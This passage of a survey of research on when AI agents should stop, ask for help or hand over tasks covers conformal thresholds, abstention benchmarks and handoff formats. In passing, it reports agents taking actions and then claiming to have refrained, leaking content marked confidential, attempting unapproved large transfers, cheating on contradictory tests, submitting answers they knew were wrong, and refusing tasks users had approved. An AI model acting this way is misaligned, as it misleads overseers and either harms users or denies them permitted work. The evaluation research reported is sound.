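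*Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses two thresholds to decide when a reasoning model should stop. One stops the model when it has probably found the right answer, and the other when it probably won't solve the problem within its budget. The user can set a limit on errors, such as wrong answers among the problems stopped early. Like Shaikh's method, this saves computation but doesn't deal with actions that change the world.

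### KnowNo

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) developed a way to guarantee the success rate of whole plans. Their system, KnowNo, controls a robot that may receive ambiguous instructions, such as "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. At each step, a language model proposes four actions, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps those that reach a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

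For single-step plans, KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a method for building sets of options that contain the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the user wants a 75% success rate and has 400 labelled scenarios. Conformal prediction sorts the probabilities the model gave to the right actions from highest to lowest and uses the 301st as the threshold. The right action then remains among the options in at least 301 of the 400 scenarios. This guarantees a 75% success rate on average over possible sets of labelled scenarios. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds for their particular set with 99% probability.

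One could extend this to several steps by dividing the allowed failure rate among them. For a 75% success rate over three steps, each step would need a guarantee of about 92%. Over 50 steps, each would need 99.5%, so the robot would ask for help very often.

Ren and colleagues instead give each plan a single score, the lowest probability the model assigned to the right action at any step. If the right actions in a three-step plan have probabilities of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.90, the plan's score is 0.35. A threshold of 0.35 or less keeps the right action at every step, and a higher one removes it at least once. They therefore choose the threshold from the scores of 400 whole plans, just as they would for single steps. The robot can apply this threshold at each step without knowing what comes later. Only the scenarios have to be independent, so the steps within a scenario may depend on each other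 in any way.

They tested this with a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, some of which the robot didn't know. The target success rate was 75%. The comparison method adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until the total reaches a set level.

| Method | Right plans | Completed tasks | Steps with help | Tasks with help |
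|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

In KnowNo, the robot took 42% of steps alone, but only 8% of tasks were done without help. That is close to the 7% (0.42³) expected for three independent steps.

The guarantee covers the robot and the person together, so it limits system risk instead of selective risk. But it rests on several assumptions:

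- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.
- The text given to the language model describes all the relevant objects correctly.
- The robot can carry out the actions it chooses.
- The person always chooses correctly, or stops the robot if the right action isn't among the options.

The labelled plans contain only runs in which every earlier action was right, so if the person chooses wrongly at the second step, the plans don't represent the situation the robot faces at the third. In the experiment by Bondi and colleagues described earlier, wrong predictions made people less accurate, and a short list without the right action could mislead the person in the same way.

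A robot can choose the right plan and still fail to carry it out. In another test, in an office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also counts every failure equally, whether the robot puts a sweet in the wrong place or a metal bowl in the microwave.

### From steps to whole trajectories

The simplest confidence score for a whole task is the product of the scores of all its steps, but multiplying them assumes independent errors. The exact formula for a run in which no error can be repaired is

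R = (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂) · … · (1 − λ_T)

where λₜ is the chance that step t goes wrong given that every earlier step went right. These chances are hard to estimate for late steps. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, only about 77 of 1,000 runs get through 50 steps without an error.

It is also unclear what "right" means for one step. Cancelling the flight is right if the agent's only goal at that moment is to cancel it, but wrong if no seat is available and the user would have preferred to keep the booking. Lin and colleagues discuss a stricter definition, which counts a step as right only if the task can still succeed afterwards. The formula is always exact under this definition, but nobody can tell during the run whether a step was right without predicting how the task will end.

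Lin and colleagues found that multiplying the steps' probabilities of success can give an estimate for the whole task that is too high or too low. On short chains of linked questions, the models were overconfident at each step, so the product of their stated confidences was too high. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, errors tended to occur in the same runs, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated how many runs had no errors.

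Several methods are designed to account for how uncertainty carries over from one step to the next. SAUP adds up the uncertainty of all steps but gives more weight to steps that matter more in the current situation. For example, doubt about which booking to cancel could count more than doubt about the wording of a search. Bouchard and Chauhan describe UProp as separating the uncertainty of the current decision from uncertainty inherited from earlier ones.

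Another method described by Lin and colleagues allows for recovery by treating the agent as moving between states. Suppose an agent can be "progressing" or "stuck":

| Current state | Succeeds | Fails | Progressing at the next step | Stuck at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressing | 20% | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| Stuck | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Solving two equations gives the chance of eventual success, which is 83% for an agent that is progressing and 50% for one that is stuck. In this model, a stuck agent can still succeed, whereas the formula for R treats every error as final. These numbers could serve as p in the travel example, as long as the states capture what matters. A single "stuck" state would be too crude if it covered runs both before and after the cancellation.

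A trajectory score can also be computed directly from the whole record of a run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a model on past runs to predict success from patterns in the agent's confidence over time. *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, by Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, examines how an agent's reasoning moves between general plans and fine details. Their classifier predicted a software engineering agent's failures with an AUROC of 0.89.

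They also used the classifier to reject poor attempts at science olympiad problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 made five attempts at each problem, and using the classifier to choose among them raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given about 83%. The method didn't work on a set of multiple-choice science questions or on reasoning by the model Qwen3-30B, so a score that works for one model and task may fail on another. Choosing among finished attempts is also only possible if they have no side effects, which rules out tasks such as cancelling a flight.

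*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines risk scores from all the steps of a run and uses conformal risk control to decide whether to accept the run. Like KnowNo, it treats the whole run as one case, so it allows any dependence between steps but needs calibration data from separate runs. It proves that a guarantee based only on the final answer doesn't limit errors earlier in the run. For example, the travel agent's last message may be accurate even if it cancelled the flight too early.

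The guarantee limits the share of all runs that both contain a failure and are accepted by the system. The error rate among accepted runs can be much higher, as with Basu's cap on reused responses.

Preventing a bad commit action requires estimating the chance of success at each point in the run, not just at the end. Lin and colleagues tested such estimates with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all points in a run also hid the agents' overconfidence at later points.

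## Tests of whether agents stop when they should

Most tests of agents count completed tasks, so their scores don't show whether a failing agent stopped for a good reason or did damage. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian write that graders for web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. They take this observation from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), a study of 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks. Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to help inspect the logs and found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks, which nobody had reported before.

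Scores can also be too generous. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulate customers who ask an agent for help, then compare the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct one. If a customer wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The correct database is then the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. (The 38% applies only to the airline tasks, though Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian quote it for τ-bench as a whole.) An agent that does nothing also passes the same tasks on every attempt, whereas GPT-4o solved fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all of eight attempts.

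Even safety tests often don't record whether an agent stopped safely. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 safety tests. Only 26 recorded a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 58 didn't record it at all. Bouke found that 79 of the tests didn't distinguish between an agent that ran out of attempts and one that failed.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

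AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests each agent on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task where the agent should act and one where it should abstain. The two tasks differ in a single detail of the request, the tools or the environment. In one task that calls for abstention, the user asks the agent to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then prepare a briefing on it. The year is 2024 in the file's own data but 2025 in the official register.

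The pairs cover eight reasons to abstain. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. The examples below are illustrations, and the last column averages the published results of the 17 models tested.

| Reason to abstain | Example | When the agent can see it | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | No travel date | Before using tools | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out my booking" | Before using tools | 39% |
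| Conflicting constraints | A direct flight with a stop in Paris | Before using tools | 33% |
| High stakes | Wiring a very large sum | Before using tools | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | No tool for making payments | Before using tools | 67% |
| Tool failure | The fare check returns an error | While working | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different years | While working | 28% |
| Emergent risk | Cancelling one flight would void the whole trip | While working | 55% |

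Models did best when they lacked a working tool and worst when two pieces of information contradicted each other. How early the problem became visible mattered much less.

An agent that ignores the content of the tasks can't score well on these pairs. If it always acts, it gets every abstain task wrong, so it gets no pair right. If it always refuses, it also scores zero. If it acts at random with probability p, it gets a pair right with probability p · (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

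Liu and colleagues check both the agent's log and its final message. A program searches the log for the commit actions that the task is about, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent refuses, asks for clarification or does neither in the message. In the 131 pairs where the agent is asked to change something, the log and the message must agree. In the other 132 pairs, the agent is asked only for information, so Liu and colleagues use only the message.

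| Model | Act tasks right | Abstain tasks right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 points higher than Opus 4.7 on the act tasks, the only kind that an ordinary benchmark contains. But Flash failed to abstain on more than half of the abstain tasks. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the abstain tasks than on the act tasks.

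A model's ability to do a task is a poor predictor of whether it knows when not to do it. If success on the act task and the abstain task in a pair were unrelated, the average success rates would imply that models got both right in about 47.6% of pairs. The actual average was 45.7%, because models were slightly less likely to abstain correctly when they had solved the pair's act task. Newer models didn't always abstain better. The Claude and Gemini families improved on abstain tasks from one generation to the next, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved on act tasks but got worse at abstaining.

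The models were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. Their messages amounted to a refusal in 63% of abstain runs with commit actions at stake and in 62% of those that asked only for information. Chow's rule sets a higher threshold when errors are more serious, so one would expect more refusals in the first group, although the two groups contain different tasks.

### Four ways to end an abstain task

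Combining the log with the final message gives four possible outcomes:

| What the agent did | What its message conveyed | Share of abstain runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | A refusal or a question | 59.9% |
| Held back | Neither | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | No refusal | 19.7% |
| Went ahead | A claim that it had refrained | 2.6% |

Agents in the second row did no harm, but the user may not find out that the task is unfinished. The last row is the post-hoc abstention described earlier, which occurred in 115 runs. The rate varied widely. On abstain tasks with commit actions, it was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Seventeen of the 115 runs were on tasks that asked only for information. The benchmark checks only the message on those tasks, so it counted these runs as correct.

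When the reason to abstain appeared during the work, the agent had already received it in a tool result in 74% of failed runs and continued anyway, so more searching wouldn't have prevented these failures. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and then produced the protected content. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

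An automated pipeline wrote the tasks and the 42 simulated environments. Three people who reviewed a sample of 100 pairs rated 94 to 98 of them as well designed, so faulty tasks can explain only a small part of the errors. But each model tried each task only once, and the judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have released stronger ones since, so 59.5% may no longer be the limit.

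### Stopping because a precondition is unmet

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause, which they call "informed abstention", that doesn't rely on the agent to notice a problem. They give three reasons for pausing: a specification gap (missing information), a verification gap (something unconfirmed, including whether the last action worked) and an authority gap (no explicit approval).

To detect these gaps, they put a program between the agent and its tools. Before a call goes through, the program checks that every required field is filled. For sensitive calls, a separate model, GPT-4o, checks the conversation for the user's approval. GPT-4o isn't given the agent's reasoning or instructions, so text that misleads the agent is less likely to mislead it. After the call, the program checks for the expected change up to five times, half a second apart, and issues a warning if the change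 doesn't appear.

The test used 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and server management. In 120 hazardous scenarios the agent should pause, and in 24 safe ones the user has already approved the action. The request for Sarah's bonus in the earlier example is one of the hazardous ones. The table gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent paused or gave a warning, and then the share of safe ones it completed.

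| Model | No policy | Instruction to be careful | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Without a policy, Llama usually went ahead, whereas Opus 4.6 held back on most tasks the user had approved. When instructed to be careful, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks. With the runtime check, each of the seven models paused or warned in 87.5% to 91% of hazardous scenarios and completed 75% to 92% of safe ones.

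The runtime check probably accounts for only part of the improvement. In that condition, the agent's instructions also told it not to ask again if the user had already confirmed an action. The other two conditions lacked this instruction, and repeated requests for confirmation were a large part of the problem. In the condition without a policy, the prompt told the agent to proceed efficiently and not to delay, so that condition wasn't neutral either. A fairer comparison would give the agent the same instructions with and without the runtime check.

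Runs with and without the check were also measured differently. For runs without it, a language model classified only the agent's final message, not the log, so an agent that paid the bonus and then claimed to be waiting for approval would have counted as safe. In runs with the check, some actions counted as "blocked" had already happened, because a failed verification only produces a warning afterwards. However, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9% to 12.5% of hazardous scenarios to agents that declined without calling a tool. If so, those runs did no harm either, and the rate of dangerous actions was lower than the figures suggest.

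The sample is also smaller than it looks. The team wrote 24 scenarios and had a language model paraphrase each one five times, so the 24 safe scenarios are four originals and their paraphrases. Results on paraphrases give little evidence about new situations.

### A precondition or a confidence threshold?

A confidence threshold can miss problems that a simple check would find. Suppose an agent restarts a server, and restarts succeed 99% of the time. With a 95% threshold, the agent reports success without looking, and one time in a hundred the server is down. Looking takes half a second. If a check costs k and an unnoticed failure costs L, checking is worthwhile when

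(1 − p) · L > k

where p is the chance that the restart worked. At 99%, that is true whenever the failure costs more than a hundred times as much as the check. A threshold also can't detect missing approval, however confident the agent is.

A precondition check has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't detect a wrong value in a filled field. Suppose a user asks on Wednesday for a flight "next Friday", meaning Friday of the following week, and the agent enters this Friday's date. The date field is filled, a seat is available, and the user approves "the Friday morning flight to Oslo" without noticing the date, so all three checks pass. If the agent interprets the request ten times and gets this Friday only six times, an agreement threshold above 60% would catch the mistake.

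The two methods therefore work better together. The precondition check can rule out calls that nobody should make at any confidence level, and a threshold can then flag doubtful values in the rest. Setting a threshold requires labelled runs, while the check requires someone to write down the preconditions of every tool, which is manageable for a few payroll functions but not for hundreds of interfaces.

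Checking for approval still involves a trade-off between errors and abstentions, because the guard is a classifier that can be wrong. A stricter guard blocks more unauthorised actions but also more authorised ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this balance adjustable, but they report results for only one setting of the guard.

### Asking a useful question

An agent that lacks information can often get it by asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do so on 150 software tasks and 150 database queries. The researchers removed or obscured three to five pieces of information, which they call blockers, in each task. For example, an agent might have to find "quick pit stops" in motor races without a definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. This colleague is a language model that gives the missing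 information if a question concerns a blocker and otherwise replies only that the question is irrelevant.

Most blockers become visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but about 11% when it saw only the task description. This supports the earlier point that a confidence score computed before the work begins misses much of the relevant information.

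Trinh and colleagues score the questions by recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves, and precision, the share of questions that concern a blocker. They combine the two in a single score:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The table shows the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

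| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. These rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers will resolve all four only 14% of the time. The table allows three attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt should be lower.

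The Trinh team also looked at why agents failed. GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and acted confidently on wrong assumptions. Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of its failures to do what the user wanted, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The agents tested in AgentAbstain also continued after seeing a reason to stop, so better detection alone won't be enough to make agents stop when they should.

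Training can help with both problems. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about an unresolved blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of blockers found. If a question has a probability p of being relevant, its immediate reward is positive on average when

0.3 · p − 0.1 · (1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 25%. The final reward makes asking attractive at even lower probabilities. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although each test set contained only 30 tasks.

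Every task in HiL-Bench contains blockers, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone with questions about a complete request. The simulated colleague also answers at once and is always right, so the results don't account for the delay in waiting for an answer or the risk that the answer is wrong.

### Stopping in time

*Agentic Abstention*, by Han Luo, Bingbing Wen and Lucy Lu Wang, appeared at about the same time as AgentAbstain. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts tasks from WebShop (online shopping), Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and AbstentionBench so that some become impossible. A task may be impossible because the request is vague or assumes something false, or because the environment lacks the product the user wants or something the task depends on. The benchmark measures whether an agent stops and how quickly. Bouke's summary of what is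 evidently the same work lists three labels: timely, delayed and failed abstention.

An agent can't know that a shop doesn't stock a product until it has searched, so a test should measure how long the agent takes to stop after it has enough evidence.

An agent may reverse a correct decision to stop. Bouke reports that in HopRefusalBench, a test of search agents, further searching overturned 20% to 67% of initially correct refusals, depending on the model. In FeasiGen, another benchmark, nine models wrongly continued in 24% to 74% of 1,036 tasks that needed a tool the designers had removed.

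Agents also need a way to stop. In ImpossibleBench, the tests for a programming task contradict its description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. According to Bouke, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of one set of tasks, but in only 9% when it could flag the task for a person. The benchmark didn't record flagging as a separate outcome, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 flagged the other tasks. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. A test that recorded only how the run ended would count the failure to stop as the model's fault.

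### Predicting failure

Some tests ask an agent how confident it is instead of giving it a reason to stop. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for their confidence after each task. They measured calibration and discrimination, their term for how well confidence ranks successful runs above failed ones (the AUROC). They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. An error in the answer key can make a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

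Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Discrimination matters more than calibration for choosing which runs a person should check, as it does with classifiers.

The overall predictability score that Rabanser and colleagues use can hide this difference. It is 1 minus the average Brier score, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91, although its confidence can't distinguish its failures from its successes. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time, and states 90% confidence when it succeeds and 60% when it fails, scores only 0.85, although a threshold of 70% would separate its successes from its failures perfectly.

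### What counts as a correct stop

The same behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table shows how each test would score an agent that lacks information it needs before making a change. The third column is for the runs that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian scored without their runtime check.

| What the agent does | AgentAbstain | Informed abstention | HiL-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
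| Returns nothing | Fails | Not counted as a pause | Fails |
| Refuses and explains why | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Asks for the missing information | Passes | Passes | Passes only if it then finishes the task |
| Makes the change, then claims to have refrained | Fails | Passes if the judge believes the message | Fails |

HiL-Bench treats stopping as a step towards finishing the task, so a clear refusal earns no credit. This scoring makes sense when a knowledgeable colleague is available, but not when the task is impossible. AgentAbstain gives equal credit for refusing and for asking, even when one short question would have let the agent continue. A company choosing an agent for customer service therefore needs to know whether a benchmark rewards refusing, asking or both.

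None of these scores depends on how well a real person could continue the work. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague only answers questions, and AgentAbstain ends the run at the agent's last message. An agent can pass AgentAbstain by refusing clearly, even if the user then has to repeat all of the agent's searches.

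## What must be handed over with the task

A radiologist can read a rejected mammogram from scratch, but someone who takes over a half-finished task needs to know what has already been done. Once the travel agent from the earlier example has cancelled a flight, the traveller's original request is out of date. Someone who receives only that request will look for a booking that no longer exists.

### The parts of task state

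The table divides the task state in the travel example into nine parts. The last column gives a mistake a person would typically make if they took over without that part.

| Part | In the travel example | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and limits | A window seat on the next departure, for at most €50 extra | Buying an aisle seat or spending too much |
| Actions taken | One cancellation and one attempt to book | Repeating either of them |
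| Changes in the world | The old seat is back on sale | Relying on the old booking |
| Pending or irreversible commitments | A refund on its way, and a payment that may have gone through | Paying twice |
| Evidence | The airline's confirmation, the fare rules and the search results | Redoing the searches, or trusting a wrong claim |
| Reason for stopping | The connection failed during the booking | Retrying a step that isn't safe to retry |
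| Open options | Restoring the old flight, or choosing another seat or departure | Overlooking the best remaining choice |
| Permissions | The traveller agreed to a new flight, but not to an aisle seat | Assuming approval that nobody gave |
| Deadlines | The airline restores cancelled bookings until 11:30 | Letting the cheapest option expire |

The agent's actions and the resulting changes need separate entries because an agent can know that it sent a request without knowing whether it worked. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that a tool may return an unclear response, or that a change may take time to appear. The agent should then record the change as "unknown". If an agent buying a ticket records a failure instead, the next person may buy a second ticket, and if it records a success, the traveller may have no ticket.

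An agent that stops before the cancellation has much less to hand over. A better handoff also makes the next person more likely to succeed, but Shaikh's escalation rule assumes a fixed success rate for whoever takes over.

### The same case, handed over twice

Suppose the agent stops at 10:36, after cancelling the old flight and losing its connection while booking the new one. Its handoff might be:

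> The original flight has been cancelled, but the rebooking could not be completed. Other flights may be available. Please take over.

This is accurate, but the employee who receives it may buy a second ticket, or may spend the next hour finding out what the agent already knew. An adequate handoff for the same case could be:

> A person needs to decide by 11:30 whether to restore the 14:00 flight to Oslo or choose another. The traveller wants a window seat on the next departure, at 17:30, for at most €50 more than the old fare of €180, and must land by 22:00. I cancelled the 14:00 flight at 10:31. The airline confirmed this, and the €180 refund is pending. At 10:33 I requested seat 14A on the 17:30 flight, but the connection failed, so there may be a ticket and a charge. Both need to be checked before anything is booked. If the ticket exists, the task is done. I stopped because a second request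 could buy a second ticket. If there is no ticket, there are three options. The airline will restore the 14:00 flight free of charge until 11:30, if the seat is still unsold. At 10:36 its site also showed an aisle seat at 17:30 for €210 and a window seat at 20:15, landing at 21:45, for €195. The traveller has approved neither of these. I have attached the cancellation receipt, fare rules and search results.

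The second note starts with the decision and its deadline, and states what the employee should check before doing anything else. It includes the time of the search because someone else may buy those seats before the employee reads the note.

### Summary, checkpoint or live access

The note above is a written summary. An agent can also leave a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's state from which the same run can continue. Or the person can get live access to the environment, in this example by logging in to the airline account.

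Each way of handing over the task leaves something out. Live access shows the current bookings, but not what the traveller asked for or why the agent cancelled. A checkpoint may contain the entire conversation and every pending tool call, but it doesn't show what changed after the pause, such as which seats the airline has since sold. A summary can be wrong or omit a crucial detail.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much an account of earlier work helps when the successor can already inspect the environment. They interrupted a coding agent, Qwen3.6-27B, at fixed points in 75 software tasks, such as after its first edit or its first test result, which produced 181 handoffs. A second agent received the project's files in their current state, either alone or with the full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fields such as changed files, test results and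 remaining doubts. The table gives the median number of steps the successor took (counting actions and tool results separately) and the share of tasks that ended with a working solution.

| Received with the files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 steps, 46.4% | 49 steps, 42.5% | 175 steps, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 steps, 52.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 73 steps, 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 53 steps, 51.4% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% |
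| Structured note | 55 steps, 50.8% | 39 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Without an account of the earlier work, the successors spent many steps working out what their predecessor had changed and tested. Having an account made less difference to their success rate. The full log raised it significantly for all three successors, but the two kinds of note did so only for Devstral. With the log, Qwen solved 17 tasks that it had failed with the files alone, but it also failed 6 that it had solved with only the files.

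The log helped most, but it is too long to be practical for a person. It added about 80,000 characters to the successor's first prompt, while either kind of note added fewer than 3,000. A person reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute would need nearly an hour for the log and about two minutes for a note.

A complete log also leaves the reader to work out the current state. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested this with 739 invented tasks that GPT-5 had started. Each task had 8 to 17 requirements, such as keeping to an earlier choice or reporting a completed update. Another model, GPT-4.1, prepared the summaries and structured notes. These are the results with GPT-5.4 as the successor:

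| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured note | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct state, prepared by the researchers | 98.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement in 42% of tasks even when it received the full history, but in only 15% when it received the correct state directly. An agent handing over a task should therefore describe the task's current state as well as what has happened.

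It is less clear that the note needs fixed fields. Fixed fields worked better than prose in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but made little difference in the one by KC and Budathoki. The result also depends on the scoring. In Li and colleagues' experiment, all six successor models got more tasks fully correct with structured notes than with the end of the transcript. When the report also had to give the matching order status, five of the six did worse with structured notes, although only one of those differences was statistically clear.

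### How software pauses and resumes a run

Developers of agents often use ready-made software for pausing a run until someone approves an action. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the developer marks certain tools as needing approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes what happens when the agent calls such a tool:

1. The software records an interruption instead of running the tool.
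2. It returns the interruption along with a state from which the run can resume.
3. The application approves or rejects the pending call, usually after asking a person.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

If the person takes a long time, the application can store the state in a database and shut down. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the saved state includes earlier approvals, unfinished calls by nested agents and any context the developer has added. *Human-in-the-loop* warns developers not to put secrets in that context unless they want them stored too. It also recommends saving the version number of the agent's code, so that the right version can load the state later.

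A reviewer can approve a tool for one call or for the rest of the run. The software saves approval for the rest of the run with the state, so it still applies after a long pause. An employee who approved the cancellation tool this way, to avoid being asked again, would also have approved any later attempt to cancel the replacement flight.

LangGraph, a library from LangChain, divides an agent's work into pieces of code called nodes. A node can call the function "interrupt", which saves the state under a thread ID and waits indefinitely for an answer. When it resumes, LangGraph runs the node again from the beginning, so the code before the interrupt runs twice.

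Suppose a node buys a ticket and then pauses to ask the traveller about luggage. When the traveller answers, the node runs again from the start and buys a second ticket. LangChain recommends placing actions like the purchase after the interrupt, moving them into a separate node, or making them idempotent, so that repeating them has no further effect. For example, each purchase could carry a unique number, and the airline could return the existing ticket if it receives that number again.

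Moving the purchase after the interrupt doesn't remove the risk entirely. If the node crashes after paying but before finishing, a retry pays again. Only the airline's system can reliably prevent this, by recognising the duplicate.

Prices, stock and policies can also change while the task is paused. LangChain advises developers to read them again after a long interruption, before making any change. The new information may invalidate the approval. If the employee approved a fare of €195 and it has since risen to €320, the travel agent should ask again.

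### What a program needs and what a person needs

A checkpoint lets a program resume a paused run, but it doesn't give a person the information they need to decide. OpenAI's example program shows the reviewer the agent's name, the tool and its arguments, then asks for a yes or no. For a cancellation, the only argument could be a booking number. The reviewer couldn't tell from this whether the next flight has a free seat or whether the airline would reverse the cancellation.

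The person needs to know what they are deciding, what each choice would lead to and how long they have. They rarely need the thread ID or the exact text of every tool result, as long as they can find the evidence for a claim they doubt.

Both kinds of information matter if the person does part of the work and then returns the task to the agent. Suppose the employee books a seat by phone and then resumes the saved run. The checkpoint was saved before the call, so the agent may book a second seat. LangGraph lets a person edit the saved state before the run continues, but someone still has to enter the new booking.

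### How CHAP records a handoff

Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for recording work that people and agents share. The June 2026 version is a public draft. Participants send messages to a program called the Coordinator, which checks them against the workspace's rules and adds the accepted ones to a log. For the travel task, the log could contain three kinds of event:

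- **Abstention.** The agent declares that it should not decide and gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit to its authority. This distinguishes a deliberate stop from a crash or a timeout.
- **Escalation.** The Coordinator passes the case to a suitable person or group.
- **Handoff.** Someone proposes to transfer the task, with a summary, its current status, the next action, any blockers and the policies that apply. Once the receiver accepts, the Coordinator reassigns the task.

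The acceptance step prevents a common failure in which the sender thinks they have handed over the task but the receiver never saw it. The list of contents has no separate entry for irreversible changes, so the sender would have to include the cancelled flight under status or blockers.

CHAP has a message type for brief questions, called a "whisper", with fixed answers, a time limit and a default. The agent could ask the traveller to choose between the aisle seat and the old flight, and restore the old flight at 11:25 if the traveller hasn't answered.

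The Coordinator changes a task's state and writes the log entry together, so neither can happen without the other. But this guarantee doesn't cover the airline's systems, so if the agent crashes after paying but before reporting the payment, the log won't include the payment. Similarly, CHAP's rollback command adds a correction to the log but can't restore a cancelled flight.

In deployments with digital signatures, each log entry is linked to the previous one, so later tampering can be detected, but the entries may still be false. Shahid and colleagues say CHAP can't prevent dishonesty or carelessness, such as an agent inventing a citation or a person approving a draft without reading it. They also list empirical evaluation as future work.

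### When the agent's account is wrong

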